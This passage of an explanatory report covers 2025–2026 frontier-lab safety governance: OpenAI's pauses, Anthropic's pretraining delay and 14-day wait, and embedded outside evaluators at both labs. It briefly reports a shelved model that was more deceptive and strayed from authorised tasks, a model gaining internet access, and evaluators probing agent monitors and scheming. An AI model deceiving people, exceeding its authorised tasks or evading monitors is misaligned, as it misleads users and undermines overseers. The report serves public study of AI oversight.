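Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI had no proper plan for this situation. The company's framework calls for a halt to development at the critical level, but it left the safeguards for such models to a later update, due before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not written that update when Astra arrived, so it chose the safeguards as it went. The criticism seems fair. If a rule stops work until certain conditions are met but nobody has written the conditions, safety staff have much less to rely on. Still, the threshold served its first purpose, which was to make the company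 slow down before it was certain.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Just over three weeks later, another model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It is unclear whether that model came from the restarted run. The second halt shows that the August measures had not closed every gap, and that OpenAI was willing to stop twice in two months with competitors close behind.

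GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because nothing had gone wrong in public. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Test results had much more influence on the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra than on the release of GPT-4o, whose launch party took place before its results were in.

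Even here, OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial motives. A model that deceives users and strays from its task is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was already preparing a better version. The harder case would be a model that customers liked despite safety staff's reservations, as with GPT-4o in April 2025.

Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee has also delayed models, both through its two formal requests and by often asking for information or data before a final review. He said there had been no pushback. That is hard to interpret without knowing which models were delayed, when, or for how long. Executives may have accepted the committee's authority, or the requests may have been small enough that nobody minded.

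### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, when OpenAI did. But by the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the key passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for its model weights, and no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

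Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A reader of the essay, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety.

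Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei described this as an experiment and a first small step. The concern is that AI now does much of the work of building AI, so each model could help produce the next one faster than people can check either model.

In practice, the wait works as a stage review with a fixed length. Under the promise as written, safety researchers may use the new model on the first day and capability researchers must wait two weeks, so the safety researchers get a head start that the launch date can't shorten. But Anthropic has long held that safety and capability research are hard to separate, and a project to make the model follow instructions more reliably could count as either. The effect of the wait will therefore depend more on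 how people classify projects during those 14 days than on who wrote the promise.

Critics thought both measures were far too small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes the group's wider disagreement with Amodei. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement, while Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

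Two or three days is about 6 percent of six weeks. Both figures can be right because they measure different delays. A lab that starts its next model six weeks late may lose much of its lead over a rival. But the date when somebody builds a dangerous system moves far less, because rivals keep going and Anthropic's own researchers keep finding better methods while the large training run waits.

The waiting period does better in a similar calculation because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The 37-day delay equals between two and three full waits. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model,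 which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the offer left him nearly speechless.

All of these numbers come from models of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, though the reasoning behind them is more so. A delay improves safety mainly through what people do with the extra time. Six weeks could be valuable if Anthropic's security team uses them to finish work that it would otherwise have done too late. Forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive don't account for that benefit.

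### What a list of pauses can prove

A pause proves that a lab's leaders were willing, at least once, to accept a visible setback. That matters because before 2026 there was little public evidence that a frontier lab would stop a large training run for safety reasons. Labs can do so despite competition, contrary to what some people thought.

It is much harder to infer that the safety staff have power. None of the announcements identifies who first asked for the halt or who resisted it, and most of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay are better evidence because no incident forced them, but an executive may still have made either decision without pressure from a safety team.

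The number of pauses is a poor measure too. One lab might find a fault on the third day of training and fix it within hours, while another finds the same fault in the tenth week and has to stop for a fortnight. The second lab would record more pausing despite having the worse process. If embedding safety staff with the people who build the models works as its supporters hope, it should eventually lead to fewer major halts.

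The public record doesn't show how often somebody asked for a halt and didn't get one. Suppose a lab stops work six times in a year. Its safety staff usually get their way if they asked for eight halts, but usually don't if they asked for 80. The record would look the same in both cases, and a lab has good reason to announce the six halts and keep quiet about the other requests. The responders' advice of 27 June became public only because a later attack led to an investigation.

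A lab could settle much of this by logging every request to stop or delay work and letting someone outside management publish the totals. The log would record the date, the team that made the request, the person who decided and the result. OpenAI could begin with the public report on progress towards its mission that its agreements with the attorneys general require each year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in that report when and how the board's committee delayed or halted a release. The report would be more useful still if it included the requests that OpenAI's leaders turned down.

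## Outside evaluators work inside the labs, 2025–2026

Since 2025, AI labs have let outside testers see more of how they work. Most of these testers belong to small organisations whose reputations depend on publishing what they find. Because publishing that information can reduce a lab's lead over its rivals, every visit has needed an agreement on what the testers may see and what they may say afterwards.

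### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six models. The companies gave each other access through their developer services and relaxed some outer safeguards, but did not share weights, training data or unreleased models.

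Each company published its results in late August. Anthropic tested the models in invented high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. It argued that labs should compare such tests because no single team can think of every useful scenario, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions and got more wrong.

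The cost of the exercise is not public, but it was probably low, since both companies used existing tests on models that were already running. Each company also had to trust a competitor with a list of its models' faults, and that trust was limited. The same summer, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the joint tests.

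The exercise showed that two rivals could publish unflattering results about each other and themselves. But it covered only finished models, so neither company learned how the other monitored its training runs or made release decisions.

### One deleted passage

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the "High" danger level for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, to assess its methods. The reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

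METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result might decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected version.

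OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table shows eight as adopted, plus one urgent request that METR considered only partly met. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process" and later that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI ran its tests, but not what result would have changed the decision.

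METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had to send OpenAI its write-up for approval before publishing it in October. METR's discussion of the criteria had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the change in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had stayed the same.

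OpenAI had a reasonable case for the deletion, since researchers will stop showing reviewers rough drafts if the reviewers can publish what changed. But the deleted comparison concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. It might have shown that OpenAI had removed something important, or only that it had tidied a paragraph. Readers can at least see from the footnote that they should be careful with this part of the review.

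*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated both the testers' own work and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors whatever they found, though some declined payment.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report. This order makes it harder for a company to object to a conclusion by objecting to a sentence, but the company still controls much of the evidence.

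### Why evaluators wanted to move in

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the argument for putting outside evaluators inside the labs. It began during an internal evaluation, so an outside group that tested only the final model before release would have arrived too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. A tester who questions a model over the internet can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every job, or whether anyone reads the alerts.

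METR had already tried working inside a lab. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The second was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

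Charnock and colleagues point out that regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site. They acknowledge that outside evaluators may come across a lab's trade secrets by accident, that a company may fear what the evaluators will find, and that hosting them takes staff away from other work. Their proposed remedies include supervising the evaluators, making them wait before joining a competitor, using standard contracts and appointing someone at the company to help them. They want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive facts from these reports, but not unfavourable findings.

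### What Anthropic promised and did

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

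Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is so large that it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees. But it also helps other companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to help clients use Claude. A damning report on Claude would therefore be awkward for the Accenture consultants who sell it.

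On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

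In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the development of new models. The report alarmed people who worry about AI building more powerful AI with little human involvement, and some called for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company, so the assessment may not have depended much on the new access. But it does show that METR, Anthropic's main evaluator, could publish something uncomfortable about the company.

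### Four organisations at OpenAI

Before choosing evaluators, OpenAI described how it wanted to work with them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles gave a lab time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and let the lab ask for redactions. OpenAI wanted assessors to check the evidence in its safety cases, whether staff had followed the conditions, and whether training rewarded deception.

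In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, which studies scheming; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining how AI agents behave; and METR. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a missing detail.

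| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | — | — | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
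| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software | Samples of saved versions, model output and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
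| Payment | — | — | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Disputes | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential facts, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with redactions and nothing about internal models |

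If Apollo's team works full time, it will spend roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. That should be enough time to investigate a strange result rather than just note it. METR may choose its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. It also has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's role is different because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a supplier that helps engineers debug a training run is doing safety work more than inspection, and the public will probably learn less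 from it.

Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but they can't publish results about any such model. The published results will therefore leave out much of what embedded evaluators are there to see. The full findings will go to the board's safety committee, which would have to decide for itself whether to act.

### The right to describe one's own limits

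Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, a tester would have needed permission to disclose most of this.

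An invented example shows why the right is useful. Suppose an evaluator asks for 10,000 transcripts of a model at work, receives 2,000 and finds no deception. If the model deceives people in one transcript out of 1,000, a random sample of 2,000 has about a one in seven chance of including no deceptive transcripts. For a random sample of 10,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A reader who knows only that the evaluator "found no deception" can't tell how many transcripts it checked. The reader also needs to know whether the company picked the 2,000 transcripts, because these odds apply only to a random sample.

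The right also gives the company more reason not to refuse requests. A manager who turns down a request for monitoring records knows that the refusal will appear in a public report, perhaps along with the safety claim that nobody could check as a result.

Apollo may explain that a redaction weakened its argument, but the explanation can't replace the missing evidence, and readers will have to take Apollo's word for what the argument was. If OpenAI refused most of what an evaluator needed, the report would be honest but contain very little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

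### How far this falls short of Altman's promise

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to" that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme's four evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Even Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer without this approval who thinks a monitor was off for a weekend therefore can't discuss it privately with Apollo. Apollo also may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can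 report that it declined.

The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer's remark may be out of date or wrong. The limits on contact are harder to defend. In May, OpenAI staff missed the significance of their agents' odd behaviour. An outsider reading their messages might have asked the right question, but an evaluator who sees only selected records has to know what to request.

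OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a visitor may see very sensitive material on one subject and nothing about the rest of the company. But OpenAI's reply doesn't address the complaint about Altman's promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and fears that the company is backing away from it, but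 he welcomes its choice of partners and its decision to invite them without being forced to.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. If that assessment has the same narrow limits, the November terms will be hard to describe as a cautious beginning.

### The dismissed researchers

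The rules on talking to evaluators were sensitive because of a dispute a few weeks earlier. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

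Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it.

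Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR.

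OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. It did not publish specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. The claim that METR was the reason comes from Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him.

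The public evidence isn't enough to decide between them. A company can have good grounds for dismissing someone but be unable to explain them without revealing more confidential information. It could also use a broad secrecy rule against people it finds inconvenient. The three may not have lost their jobs for the same reason, since Korbak and Wang described different accusations.

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and the two signed a new agreement about six weeks later. The November terms were narrower than Altman's promise, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

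The effect on other employees may last longer. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who has heard that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR will be careful with the next evaluator, whether or not the story is true. OpenAI's list of approved contacts may help, because the people on it know they have permission to talk. But they still need to know which documents and details they may share, and being METR's official contact did not protect Korbak.
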